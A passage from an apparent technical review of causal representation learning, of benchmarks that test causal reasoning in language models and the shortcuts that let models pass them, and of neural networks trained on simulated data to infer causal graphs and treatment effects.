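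They tested the idea on simulated pictures of a robot arm that touches lights, which can switch on other lights. Their model scored 0.97 out of 1 for separating the variables and recovered the graph without errors. A similar model that assumed independent variables scored 0.34 and made five errors in the graph. In other simulations, the method worked reliably with up to about ten variables. It had difficulty when the lights could only be on or off, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

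Newer methods can handle such variables in some cases. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) used 10,000 simulated pictures of a seesaw, each reduced to 256 black or white pixels, and exactly recovered the graph over four discrete latent variables.

### Experiments on hidden variables

Pairs are impossible in many experiments. A biologist who destroys a cell to measure it cannot measure the same cell again after a treatment, but can compare groups of treated and untreated cells. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, studied this kind of unpaired data, assuming that both the effects of the latent variables on one another and the mixing function are linear. They prove that undisturbed data plus one experiment on each latent variable are enough to recover the variables and the graph, if each experiment cuts that variable off from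 its causes. The researchers do not need to know which variable each experiment affected.

In the worst case, all these experiments are necessary. Squires and colleagues give an example with two latent variables and two measurements. In one model, Z₂ affects Z₁:

Z₂ = ε₂, Z₁ = -Z₂ + ε₁, X₁ = -2Z₁ + 2Z₂, X₂ = 2Z₁ - Z₂.

In the other, the latent variables are independent:

Z₂ = ε₂, Z₁ = ε₁, X₁ = -2Z₁ + 4Z₂, X₂ = 2Z₁ - 3Z₂.

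Substituting the noise terms gives X₁ = -2ε₁ + 4ε₂ and X₂ = 2ε₁ - 3ε₂ in both models. An experiment on Z₂ that cuts the variance of ε₂ from 1 to 1/4 doesn't distinguish the models, because the variance of X₁ falls from 20 to 8 in both. We can distinguish them with an experiment on Z₁. If we cut Z₁ off from Z₂ in the first model and keep the variance of Z₁'s noise at 1, X₁ and X₂ have variances of 8 and 5. No experiment on a single variable in the second model gives both variances.

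When the variables are known, experiments on all but one of them are enough to recover the graph. When they are hidden, experiments on all of them are needed in the worst case. If the experiments only weaken or alter a variable's dependence on its causes, they reveal which variables are upstream of which, but not which are direct causes. Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal (2024), in *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants*, extend the result to systems with more hidden variables than measurements.

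Von Kügelgen and colleagues drop the assumption of linearity. For two latent variables, they prove that undisturbed data and one experiment on each variable are enough, unless the distributions match in a finely tuned way. For more than two, their theorem requires two different experiments on each variable, and researchers must know which two datasets come from experiments on the same variable. Researchers must also know the number of latent variables, the mixing function must be smooth, reversible and free of noise, and every experiment must remove all influence of the targeted variable's causes on it. If an experiment changed only the noise, a description without causal arrows would fit equally well.

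These theorems place conditions on the experiments instead of on the equations. Such conditions are easier to meet in a laboratory than in recordings of everyday life. The theorems also assume unlimited data and perfect training, so a method can meet all the other conditions and still fail in practice.

### A test with real light

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three methods on a physical device whose causal variables they controlled. The device is a tunnel with a coloured light at one end and a camera at the other. Two polarising filters in the tunnel dim the light by an amount that depends on the angle between the filters. The latent variables were the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. The researchers set these variables to follow the causal model each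 method assumed, so the experiment tested whether the methods could handle a real mixing function.

One method requires a linear causal model and an experiment on each variable, but allows nonlinear mixing. When researchers gave it 60,000 real pictures, the average correlation between the recovered and true variables was only 0.29, and the inferred graph averaged 7.6 errors and varied greatly between training runs. When they used the output of a noise-free simulator instead, the correlation rose to 0.89 and the errors fell to 2. The likely cause of the failure is noise from the flickering light and the camera, which the method's theory does not cover.

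A second method looks for what different measurements of the same scene have in common. It recovered the colour settings from the pictures and a set of light sensors. But it could not recover a filter's angle from the pictures and an angle sensor, even though the sensor measured the angle almost perfectly. The third method, CITRIS, uses sequences with labels showing which variable the researchers changed at each step. It failed on both the real and the simulated data, so noise alone cannot explain the result.

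We know the pictures contained the necessary information because a network trained with the correct answers could read all five settings from them. Gamella and colleagues adjusted the training settings extensively and consulted the developers of two of the methods, but they could not rule out that other network designs would have worked. Their results are strong evidence that these methods were unreliable in practice in early 2025, but they do not show that the variables are impossible to learn.

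Few real systems come with known causal variables, so newer evaluations often use simulations. *CausalVerse* (2025) provides realistic simulations of still and moving scenes whose causal variables are known. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) uses the same scenes because labels for causal variables are hard to obtain for real data.

The measures used to check whether a method has identified the causal variables can also mislead. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) found that each one it examined fails in at least one common test setting. Some give high scores to variables the method has not identified, or low scores to variables it has, and more data does not correct this.

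### Whether large datasets are varied enough

Large models learn from data gathered in a great many places and situations. This variety might supply the differences between contexts that the theorems require, without planned experiments. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes a recent theorem of this kind for normally distributed latent variables with linear effects. If the strengths of the effects and the noise vary enough across known contexts, the data identify the latent variables up to permutation and scaling. But the theorem also requires a reference condition in which the causal influences vanish, much as they would in an experiment.

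*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) has a weaker goal than recovering every latent variable. It proves that data can identify a chosen set of concepts up to a linear transformation. It also suggests that large models learn representations of this kind, which would partly explain why they do well on so many tasks. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly treats next-word prediction as inferring hidden concepts from the preceding text.

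*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, a network trained to predict the next word learns a representation that is approximately a linear transformation of the log probabilities of the latent concepts behind a text, given that text. The approximation improves when the text nearly determines the concepts. The paper tested this on simulated data from random causal graphs by checking whether a linear classifier could recover the concepts from the network's representation. It could test only indirect consequences in real language models, because nobody has a full list of the concepts behind real text.

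These results support the claim that large models contain information about many concepts in an accessible form, but they do not show that the models have separated the causal variables. A rotation is a linear transformation, so a network that stores u₁ and u₂ has still learned the variables "up to a linear transformation". Someone with labelled examples could find the combination of u₁ and u₂ that gives the lamp's brightness, but the labels would be supplying information that the training data did not.

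Different networks can learn similar representations without recovering the factors that produced the data. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes between getting the same representation from every training run and recovering those factors. It proves that for several kinds of model, including GPT-style language models, the internal layers are nearly the same across training runs, up to a rigid transformation such as a rotation. Recovering the true factors requires a further assumption about how the data arose.

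Even whether two networks learn similar representations depends on how closely their outputs match. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs models with almost the same output probabilities but very different representations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) shows that models must have similar representations if their outputs are close by a stricter measure, which compares the scores that the models convert into probabilities.

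The learner also has to be able to tell the different sources of data apart. Khemakhem and colleagues' method receives the context with each observation, and von Kügelgen and colleagues' method receives a separate dataset for each experiment. Pooling all the pictures and discarding their origins leaves a single dataset, from which the variables cannot be identified without further assumptions. A language model may have an advantage, since the surrounding text often reveals where a passage comes from. Whether this is enough remains open, and *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) leaves the identifiability of large general-purpose models to future work. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that finding interpretable features inside a network does not show that they are the only ones that fit.

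Text makes one part of the problem easier because people have already divided the world into variables and named them. A language model trained on text about wealth, chocolate and Nobel prizes does not have to find these variables in pixels. Captions could help similarly with pictures, as the extra labels in Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem. But neither text nor captions would help much with a system whose variables nobody has named, such as the internal state of an unfamiliar kind of cell.

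## Whether benchmark scores show causal reasoning

In most tests of causal reasoning in language models, the questions name the variables, so the model does not have to find them. Many questions also supply the causal graph and the relevant probabilities, leaving the model only to work out what follows. Scores on such tests have risen a great deal since 2023, but a model may get the right answers through a shortcut, a surface pattern that works on the test without the ability the test is meant to measure.

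### From correlations to causes

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a set of 207,972 questions about systems of two to six variables. In each question, the model is told which variables correlate and which are independent, and has to judge whether a causal claim about them must be true. The variables have names like A and B, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. The questions rule out hidden variables.

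Suppose that A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. The claim that A directly causes C is then valid, because only A → C ← B keeps A and B independent. Now suppose that A and B also correlate with each other, but become independent once C is known. Three graphs fit, as in the earlier example with X, Y and Z: A → C → B, A ← C ← B and A ← C → B. A causes C in only the first, so the claim is invalid. In general, the model has to find every graph that fits the correlations and check the claim in each.

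Only about 15% of the claims in the test set are valid, so a model could reach about 85% accuracy by rejecting them all. Researchers therefore use F1 on the valid claims. Random guessing scores 0.20. GPT-4 scored 0.29, and the best of the original 17 models scored 0.33.

Models trained on the questions scored well on the original test but much worse when the researchers changed its wording. The score of RoBERTa, a small language model, fell from 0.95 to 0.55 when they reworded the test questions, and GPT-3's fell from 0.86 to 0.47 when they renamed the variables. Renaming variables doesn't change what follows from a set of correlations, so part of what these models had learned was how the questions were written.

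Reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer, do much better. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, gave two of them a prompt listing the steps of the statistical method PC. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.66 and DeepSeek-R1 0.65. When each step had its own prompt and a program passed the results from one step to the next, the scores rose to 0.84 and 0.80. The models made almost no mistakes in finding the links, and most of their errors came in the last steps.

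The prompts specified which procedure to use, so these scores show that the models can carry it out, but not that they would have chosen it. Instructions alone do not ensure high scores. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar report that most of the models tested with an earlier method, which had eight such steps, scored below 0.5. Their own experiments used only the original test questions, so it is unclear whether renaming the variables would still hurt performance.

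### Questions on all three levels

Jin and several of the same researchers also released CLadder in 2023. It contains 10,112 yes-or-no questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out, each question supplies the causal graph and the numbers, so CLadder tests formal reasoning in a closed setting. Some questions use familiar variables, some replace one of these with something irrelevant, such as ear shape, and some use invented words for all the variables.

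In an example from *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026), talent and hard work both affect admission to elite institutions, and they have a correlation of -0.66 among admitted students. The question is whether talent affects hard work in this group, and the correct answer is no. Admission is a collider (a common effect of the two variables), and selecting people by a common effect can make its causes correlate.

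To see why, suppose that half of all applicants are talented and, independently, half are hard-working. The institution admits everyone who is at least one of the two. All the untalented students it admits are hard-working, but only half of the talented ones are. The correlation between talent and hard work is -0.5 among admitted students, although it is zero among applicants.

In 2023, GPT-3.5 scored 52.2% on CLadder, according to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), barely better than guessing. GPT-4 scored 62.0%, or 70.4% with a prompt that set out the steps of causal inference. Vamosi and Forkert used a similar prompt to test two open reasoning models, each with 32 billion weights, on the full set:

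| Model | Association | Intervention | Counterfactuals | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with steps | 83.4% | 67.5% | 62.1% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 90.7% | 77.3% | 67.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.8% | 89.8% | 71.5% | 84.2% |

When the two open models could criticise each other's answers, their overall scores rose to 87.5% and 89.4%. Three trained graduate students scored 94.8% on a random sample of 100 questions.

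Recalled facts do not explain the models' scores. Qwen3 scored 85.0% on questions with familiar variables and 83.1% on questions with invented words. But a shortcut in the wording or the numbers could work equally well on both sets of questions.

### Passing CLadder without causal reasoning

In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found several such shortcuts in the program that generates the questions. For example, a question may give the chance of recovery as 0.3 without a treatment and 0.5 with it, then ask whether giving the treatment would increase the chance. One can answer nearly all questions of this type by comparing the first two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", even though some of the questions list seven probabilities.

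The correct answers to collider questions don't depend on the numbers. The program always marks "no" as correct if the question is whether one cause affects the other, and "yes" if the question is whether it does *not* affect the other.

Clarke and colleagues tested how well such patterns predict the answers by training a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees. Its inputs included the question's length, its first, second and last probabilities, and whether it contained certain phrases. The classifier had no representation of the causal graph, yet it answered 86.8% of the questions correctly.

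Language models can also quickly learn to pass the test. Four open models with 3 to 32 billion weights scored between 52% and 64% on newly generated questions. All four scored over 80% after training on 2,000 public CLadder questions, and over 94% after training on 16,000. The models improved at about the same rate despite their different sizes, which Clarke and colleagues take as a sign of surface learning.

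These results show that a high score on CLadder is weak evidence of causal reasoning. Newly generated questions don't solve the problem, since they contain the same patterns. GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% on new questions and between 94.1% and 95.2% on the four public sets, so it had not merely memorised the public answers. It could still have learned the patterns from the public sets, because copies of CLadder are widely available online.

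Comparing two probabilities is the correct way to calculate a treatment's effect if nothing confounds the treatment and the outcome. The comparison can fail when there is confounding, as with the imaginary drug described earlier, and a test of causal reasoning needs many cases where it fails. But when Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated questions about interventions and counterfactuals at random in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, 57.9% could be answered by a simpler calculation from a lower level of Pearl's hierarchy.

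Dai and colleagues also checked 50 CLadder questions by hand. Eight had missing information, ambiguous wording or a wrong answer. The sample is small, but it suggests that small differences between high scores mean little.

### What the models actually use

Clarke and colleagues argue that leading models probably pass CLadder by using patterns learned from its public data. They tested this by deleting information that a formal solution requires. When they removed the background conditions, the graph description, or both, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed the first probability, the second, or all of them, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

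Removing the graph has little effect, which shows that most of the questions can be answered without it, but models may still use the graph when they have it. If a question mentions no confounder, a sensible guess is to compare the two probabilities. The remaining numbers may also reveal part of the graph. For example, if a question gives the chance of recovery for each combination of treatment and age, both probably affect recovery.

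When the probabilities are missing, 50% is not quite the right baseline, because the graph alone can sometimes settle the answer. For example, if two variables have only a common effect, neither affects the other, whatever the probabilities are. Knowledge of familiar variables can also suggest an answer. A model that has to say yes or no will use these clues, but it may still do the calculation when the probabilities are given. A more direct test would change the graph so that the correct answer changes, then check whether the model's answer changes with it.

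Another experiment by Clarke and colleagues is better evidence about ability, because it left the problem intact. They removed one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and asked GPT-5.2 each question 100 times. Removing "hard" from "hard-working" took its accuracy on one question from 100% to about zero. On a nearly identical question about other variables, it scored 8% before any change. A model that reliably did the calculation would not behave like this. But the experiment probably used the model without extended reasoning, since that is what "GPT-5.2" means elsewhere in the paper. That version scored 74.9% on this type of question. With extended reasoning, the model scored 99.1%, so it can rarely have failed like this on the unaltered questions.

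The scores by question type also fit the shortcut explanation poorly. Both GPT models in this table used extended reasoning:

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Effect on those who were treated | 99.0% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Collider | 100% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Counterfactual with fixed rules | 48.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
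| All ten types | 86.8% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

The results suggest that the language models did not rely mainly on the same patterns as the forest. GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on collider questions, where those patterns are strongest and the wording alone is enough to find the answer. Both models did well on counterfactuals with fixed rules, where the forest was at chance. They might have learned subtler patterns that the forest's inputs did not capture, but the table contains no evidence of this.

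Extended reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's overall score from 81.4% to 94.7%, and its score on counterfactuals with fixed rules from 70.1% to 94.0%. The model's training data was the same in both cases, so exposure to CLadder alone can't explain the gain, although reasoning might help a model apply a pattern it has learned.

The collider scores are evidence of a real weakness. The graph shows that neither variable affects the other, but GPT-5.6 Sol still got 30% of these questions wrong, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning got 41% wrong. The models may have mistaken the correlation among the selected people for an effect, as DeepSeek-R1 did at first in Vamosi and Forkert's example. The graduate students' score is not broken down by question type, so it does not show whether people make this mistake less often.

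### How the models were asked

Finally, Clarke and colleagues argue that success on CLadder does not carry over to a similar test. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 counterfactual questions about systems of five to nine events with invented names. No model could have read about these systems, and half of the correct answers are yes and half are no.

In one question, Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk. Plog happens if Druk does not, and Plog causes Skrim. Either Skrim or Druk causes Zimb, which leads to Yurd and then to Wrox. The task is to say whether Wrox would happen without Nuv and Splee. It would, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog happens, followed by Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox.

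In Clarke and colleagues' tests, commercial models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, no better than a coin toss. If these scores reflected the models' ability, they would be strong evidence that the models don't reason causally, since each question needs only a short series of logical steps.

But the results depend heavily on the prompt. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 52.8% with a plain question and 75.8% when told to extract the graph and work through the steps. With a more detailed procedure and worked examples, it scored 89.4%. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories, which guarantees a score of 50% in those categories. Two doctoral students scored 97.75% on a sample of 200 questions, but they too had received practice examples and guidelines.

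Clarke and colleagues label their test of the commercial models "one-word prompt". A model without extended reasoning then has to follow the whole chain of events before it writes anything, so its failure is weak evidence of what it could do if it could write out its reasoning. The prompt is a less obvious explanation for the reasoning models' failures, because they can think before they answer. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 50.3% and 52.1% with reasoning switched on, and Clarke and colleagues do not explain why.

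Other results suggest that these scores reflect the test set-up more than a limit of the models. OLMo-3.1-32B scored 50.4% in Clarke and colleagues' test, but 68.3% when Dai and colleagues tested it on the same benchmark. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model than GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 67.6% in Dai and colleagues' tests. They also class CounterBench among the benchmarks with ambiguous questions, so models could do badly because they misread a convention.

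CounterBench also has shortcuts. Clarke and colleagues' random forest scored 79.1% on it, and the four open models scored between 59% and 72% after training on 4,000 CLadder questions. If the commercial models had learned the same patterns from CLadder, they would probably have beaten chance on CounterBench too. Clarke and colleagues accept that these models are probably not using the same combination of features as the forest.

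### Whether training on causal questions transfers

If training on causal questions teaches only the patterns of one test, it should not help much on others. Dai and colleagues tried to teach something more general with UniCo, a program that generates questions of 18 types. It expresses the same causal problems in symbols, computer code and ordinary stories, and limits the share that can be answered by a simpler calculation. They trained small models on 66,603 examples and tested them on seven benchmarks made by others. For comparison, they also trained on an existing dataset built from CLadder questions:

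| Extra training for Qwen3-4B | CLadder | Corr2Cause | CounterBench | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 32.3% | 67.6% | 58.4% |
| Questions from CLadder | 82.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% | 53.6% |
| UniCo | 79.0% | 47.7% | 73.2% | 68.1% |

Training on CLadder questions raised the CLadder score most but lowered the average, as one would expect if the model had mainly adapted to one test. Training on UniCo raised the scores on all seven tests. The largest gain, from 59.3% to 76.7%, was on *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), a set of counterfactual problems written as computer code. UniCo also contains code, so this test resembled the training data. On Com², a test of everyday causal reasoning, the score rose only from 72.9% to 74.6%.

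Accuracy depended heavily on the form of the questions. Before training, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 35.4% of UniCo's symbolic questions, 19.8% of those told as stories and 16.1% of those written in code, although the causal structures came from the same distribution. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-4B, training on one form raised accuracy by about 20 points on that form and about 8 points on the other two, so much of what the model learned was specific to the form it was trained on.

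It is also unclear how much of the gain came from better causal reasoning. The training answers were worked solutions from larger models, so the small models may have learned to calculate probabilities more carefully. All the comparison datasets were also causal, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Questions without a fixed answer

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces WhatIfBench, a set of 220 open-ended questions such as how the world would differ if smartphones had never caught on. Like most real questions about what would have happened, these come without a graph or a list of probabilities. The model being tested writes an explanation, and GPT-5.4 breaks it into a graph of claims and the links between them. Half of the final score is the share of causal links that the text supports. The other half comes from criteria written for each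 question, such as whether the answer sticks to the premise and covers the main mechanisms.

GPT-5.5 scored 64.6 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.1, and the other four models scored between 52 and 56. Among answers that scored below 60, the most common fault was a causal gap, where the model described a consequence without explaining how it would come about. This gap appeared in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and in 60% to 70% of the other models'. Many weak answers also drifted from the premise, though this was much less common in GPT-5.5's than in the other models'.

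A random forest that looks for "increase" and "decrease" could not write these explanations. But the scoring rewards answers that spell out each link, so a correct but brief answer could lose points. It also measures whether the text supports a link, not whether the link holds in the real world. The automatic scores correlated well with human ratings (0.83, compared with 0.94 between human raters), which supports using them to measure how well the models explained their reasoning. They don't show whether the models' predictions were correct, which nobody can check for most of these questions.

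## Whether networks trained on simulated data can recover causal graphs

Researchers have trained neural networks to take a table of numbers and return the causal graph that produced it. Unlike a language model, such a network can't get the right answer by exploiting a question's wording, because it receives only numbers. Researchers call this approach amortised causal discovery because one long round of training replaces a separate search for each new dataset.

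### Training on simulated systems

Older methods of causal discovery start from scratch with each dataset. Some, such as PC, test which variables are independent of one another, while others score candidate graphs by how well they fit the data. The search is hard because the number of possible graphs without loops grows quickly, from 25 for three variables to about 29,000 for five and over 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten.

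Amortised discovery has four steps:

1. A simulator draws a random causal graph, with random equations and noise to go with it.
2. The simulator generates a dataset from this system, which can include interventions.
3. The network reads the dataset and gives a probability for each possible graph. Training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the true graph, then repeats the process with a new system.
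4. After training, the researchers freeze the weights and give the network data from a system whose graph they do not know.

Unlike Dasgupta and colleagues' agent, these networks learn from the correct graphs instead of rewards, and they do not choose their own experiments.

If q(G | D) is the probability that the network gives to graph G after reading dataset D, training minimises the average of -log q(G | D) over the simulated systems. With unlimited capacity and training, the network would reach

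q(G | D) = P(D | G) × P(G) / P(D),

where the simulator determines every probability on the right. In Bayesian terms, the simulator is the network's prior.

Suppose a simulator produces only pairs like X and Y in the earlier table, whose data cannot show which one is the cause. If the simulator makes X the cause half the time, the best network gives each direction a probability of 0.5. If it makes X the cause nine times out of ten, the best network always gives X → Y a probability of 0.9. If the network picks the more likely direction, it will be right in 90% of tests on the same simulator, although the data contain no information about direction.

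### How CSIvA and AVICI work

*Learning to Induce Causal Structure* (Ke, Chiappa and colleagues, 2022) introduced CSIvA, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models). It takes in the whole dataset as a grid, with a row for each variable and a column for each sample. An extra row shows which variable, if any, the experimenter set. The layers alternate between comparing the variables within one sample and comparing the samples of one variable, to produce a summary of each variable. A second transformer then predicts whether each possible arrow is in the graph, one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account. This was too hard to learn on its own, so the researchers also trained the network to predict each variable's direct causes and effects from its summary.

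AVICI, which Lorch, Sussex and colleagues (2022) describe in *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning*, alternates in the same way but calculates a separate probability for each arrow. It is designed to treat all variables alike, so reordering them only reorders the answer. This prevents it from learning that later variables never cause earlier ones, which Dasgupta and colleagues' agent may have learned. Ke and colleagues dealt with this problem by shuffling the variables in their simulated data.

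AVICI has only 4.2 million weights. Lorch and colleagues trained one version on linear systems, one on nonlinear systems and one on a simulator of gene activity. Each version took about four days to train on eight GPUs, but once trained, it takes a few seconds per dataset on an ordinary CPU.

### Results inside and outside the simulator

CSIvA made fewer errors than two strong recent methods on graphs of 30 variables when the training and test data came from the same simulator. This held for all five kinds of data that Ke and colleagues tried. Its errors fell almost steadily as they raised the share of interventional data from 0 to 100%. In graphs of up to 20 variables, hiding which variable the experimenter had set added less than one error per graph. When the test graphs had more or fewer arrows than the training graphs, no single training setting consistently worked best.

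Lorch and colleagues tested AVICI on larger changes. They used new types of graph, new ranges for the numbers in the equations, and noise of a different shape whose size varied with the causes. They also tested the linear network on nonlinear systems and vice versa. These are the F1 scores for 30 variables:

| Test | Linear, observations only | Linear, with interventions | Nonlinear, observations only | Nonlinear, with interventions |
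|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVICI, same settings as in training | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| AVICI, changed settings | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| AVICI, changed settings and trained on the other kind of equation | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Best older method, changed settings | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

AVICI still worked fairly well in the changed settings, so it had not just memorised the systems it was trained on. It beat the older methods there, even though the researchers had tuned several of them on the changed data. Its probabilities also remained reliable, differing from the actual frequency of arrows by 1 to 2.5 percentage points on average.

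Equations of a kind not seen in training were much harder for the networks. Lorch and colleagues describe the resulting scores as on par with most of the older methods, but that is generous for the network trained on nonlinear systems, which beat only one of the five older methods on observations from linear systems.

Interventions made the largest difference in the gene simulator. AVICI's F1 under changed settings was zero when it had only observational data. It rose to 0.34 when half of the data came from simulated experiments that each switched off one gene, compared with 0.09 for the best older method.

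### Where the direction of an arrow comes from

Without further assumptions, observational data can identify a causal graph only up to its Markov equivalence class, yet networks trained on simulated data often infer the correct direction of causal links. *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers* (Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues, 2024) shows that the further assumptions come from the simulator that generates the training data.

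If we know that an effect is a linear function of its cause plus noise that is independent of the cause, we can sometimes tell which of two variables is the cause. Suppose X and N are independent, each is 1 or -1 with equal probability, and Y = X + N, so Y is -2, 0 or 2. If we predict Y from X, the error is N, which is independent of X. If we predict X from Y, the best linear prediction is Y/2. Its error is 0 when Y is 2 or -2, but 1 or -1 when Y is 0, so the error depends on Y. We can therefore conclude that X is the cause. If X and N were normally distributed, the error would be independent of the predictor in both directions, and we could not tell which variable was the cause.

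Montagna and colleagues trained several CSIvA networks, each on 15,000 datasets with two variables and 1,500 samples. Most of the networks made very few errors on new datasets from the same family of systems they were trained on. They did no better than chance on a kind of equation that was not in their training data. They also sometimes failed on new kinds of noise, and it was hard to predict when. Every network performed at chance on linear systems with normally distributed noise, where the direction of causation can't be identified from the data.

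Their most revealing test used a system that fits two sets of assumptions. Let X and N be independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed distribution with density exp(-x - e^(-x)), and let Y = -X + N. The joint density of X and Y is

exp(-2x - y - e^(-x) × (1 + e^(-y))).

The density is exactly the same if Y is the cause and X = log(1 + e^(-Y)) plus a different independent noise term. A network trained only on the first model predicted X as the cause, and one trained only on the second predicted Y. A network trained equally on both was right half the time. The test data were the same in each case, so the predicted direction must have come from the training data.

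Such ambiguous pairs are extremely rare among systems with additive noise, which is a reason to train on many kinds of system at once. When Montagna and colleagues mixed several kinds of equation, the error rate on linear and nonlinear data fell from about 0.5 to about 0.2. When they mixed noise types, the error rate was below 0.1 on all but one type. But someone still has to put each type into the simulator, whereas several older methods work with any noise distribution, provided the equations have the right form.

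These experiments covered one network design, two variables and no interventions. The theoretical argument applies more generally, to any method that learns the simulator's probabilities. Such a network learns real inference, in that it works on new datasets and uses clues about causal direction. But its conclusions depend on the simulator's assumptions, and it gives answers with the same confidence when those assumptions are false.

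### When variance gives away the answer

Some of the simulator's regularities have nothing to do with how causes work in the world. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found one that affected many published tests of causal discovery. Suppose that A causes B, that B = 1.5A + N, and that A and N are independent with variance 1. Then

Var(B) = 1.5² × 1 + 1 = 3.25.

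B has a higher variance than A because it combines A's variation with its own noise, so we can find the cause by picking the variable with the lower variance. But if A is a length in metres and we convert it to centimetres, its variance becomes 10,000, and we would pick B by the same rule.

Reisach and colleagues define varsortability as the share of directed paths in a graph that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance, so 1 means that variance matches causal order perfectly and 0.5 is chance. In typical linear simulations, it averaged more than 0.94. They wrote a deliberately simple program that sorts the variables by variance and uses regression to predict each one from those before it. The program matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two well-known methods that search for a graph separately on each dataset. When the researchers rescaled every variable to the same variance,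 NOTEARS did far worse.

Lorch and colleagues and Montagna and colleagues both rescaled their data for this reason, but rescaling doesn't remove every trace of the causal order. Suppose each variable in a chain of four equals the previous one plus independent noise with variance 1. The variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the correlations between neighbours are √(1/2), √(2/3) and √(3/4), or about 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87. Rescaling leaves these correlations unchanged, so one can still guess the chain's direction by checking which way they get stronger. Reisach and colleagues showed that a rule of this kind beats chance on rescaled chains.

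AVICI may have learned such patterns. The noise in its linear training data was normally distributed, so the form of the equations could not show the direction of arrows that differ within an equivalence class. If AVICI did better than chance on those arrows, it must have used patterns in how the simulator chose its numbers. Montagna and colleagues' networks could not use such patterns with two rescaled normal variables, because only their correlation is left, and it is the same in both directions. *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (2024) presents a way to generate data that avoids several such problems.

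### Predicting effects without drawing a graph

People often want a causal graph only to calculate what an intervention would do. Some newer networks skip the graph and predict the effect directly. They are prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), which learn from simulated datasets and then take a whole new dataset as input.

Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, trained a transformer with 7.3 million weights on millions of simulated systems. For each system, the network received a table of observations, the features of a new case before treatment, and a treatment to impose on that case, and had to predict the outcome. The simulator calculated the correct answer by intervening in the system, but the network's input never included interventional data.

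As a control, the researchers trained a network called Dont-PFN on the same simulator to predict ordinary observed outcomes. It predicted the results of interventions significantly worse than Do-PFN, so Do-PFN had learned something beyond correlations. On six small causal graphs, with 100 simulated datasets for each, Do-PFN did about as well as methods that received the true graph.

One of the six graphs had a hidden confounder that made the effect impossible to identify. Robertson and colleagues prove that their training gives the best approximation on average over the simulated systems, but note that this does not make every effect identifiable. Suppose a simulator produces the two models from the first section equally often, so that P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.82 in half of the systems and 0.5 in the other half. The best single prediction is 0.66, which is wrong in both. Ideally, the network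 would report this uncertainty. Do-PFN's stated uncertainty was accurate in the confounded case, at least on simulated data.

In *CausalPFN*, Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues made a stronger assumption. They trained their network only on simulated systems that satisfy ignorability, which means that people with the same recorded features received the treatment for reasons unrelated to how they would respond. Their example is an online shop deciding whether to offer a new customer a discount, using records of past customers, products and sales. If the shop gave past discounts for reasons missing from its records, the assumption could be false, and the network was not trained on such cases.

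These networks may misestimate even the effects that ordinary methods can estimate. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Estimation* shows that existing PFNs can have a bias from the simulator that does not disappear with more data.

In *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the estimates of three such networks follow the causal effect. They built 40 simulated systems and changed each in two ways. One change reversed a confounder's influence but left the treatment's effect the same, yet CausalPFN's estimates moved considerably. The other doubled the true effect, and Do-PFN's estimates tracked this poorly. CausalFM, which was trained on several kinds of identification problem, made a mixture of both errors.

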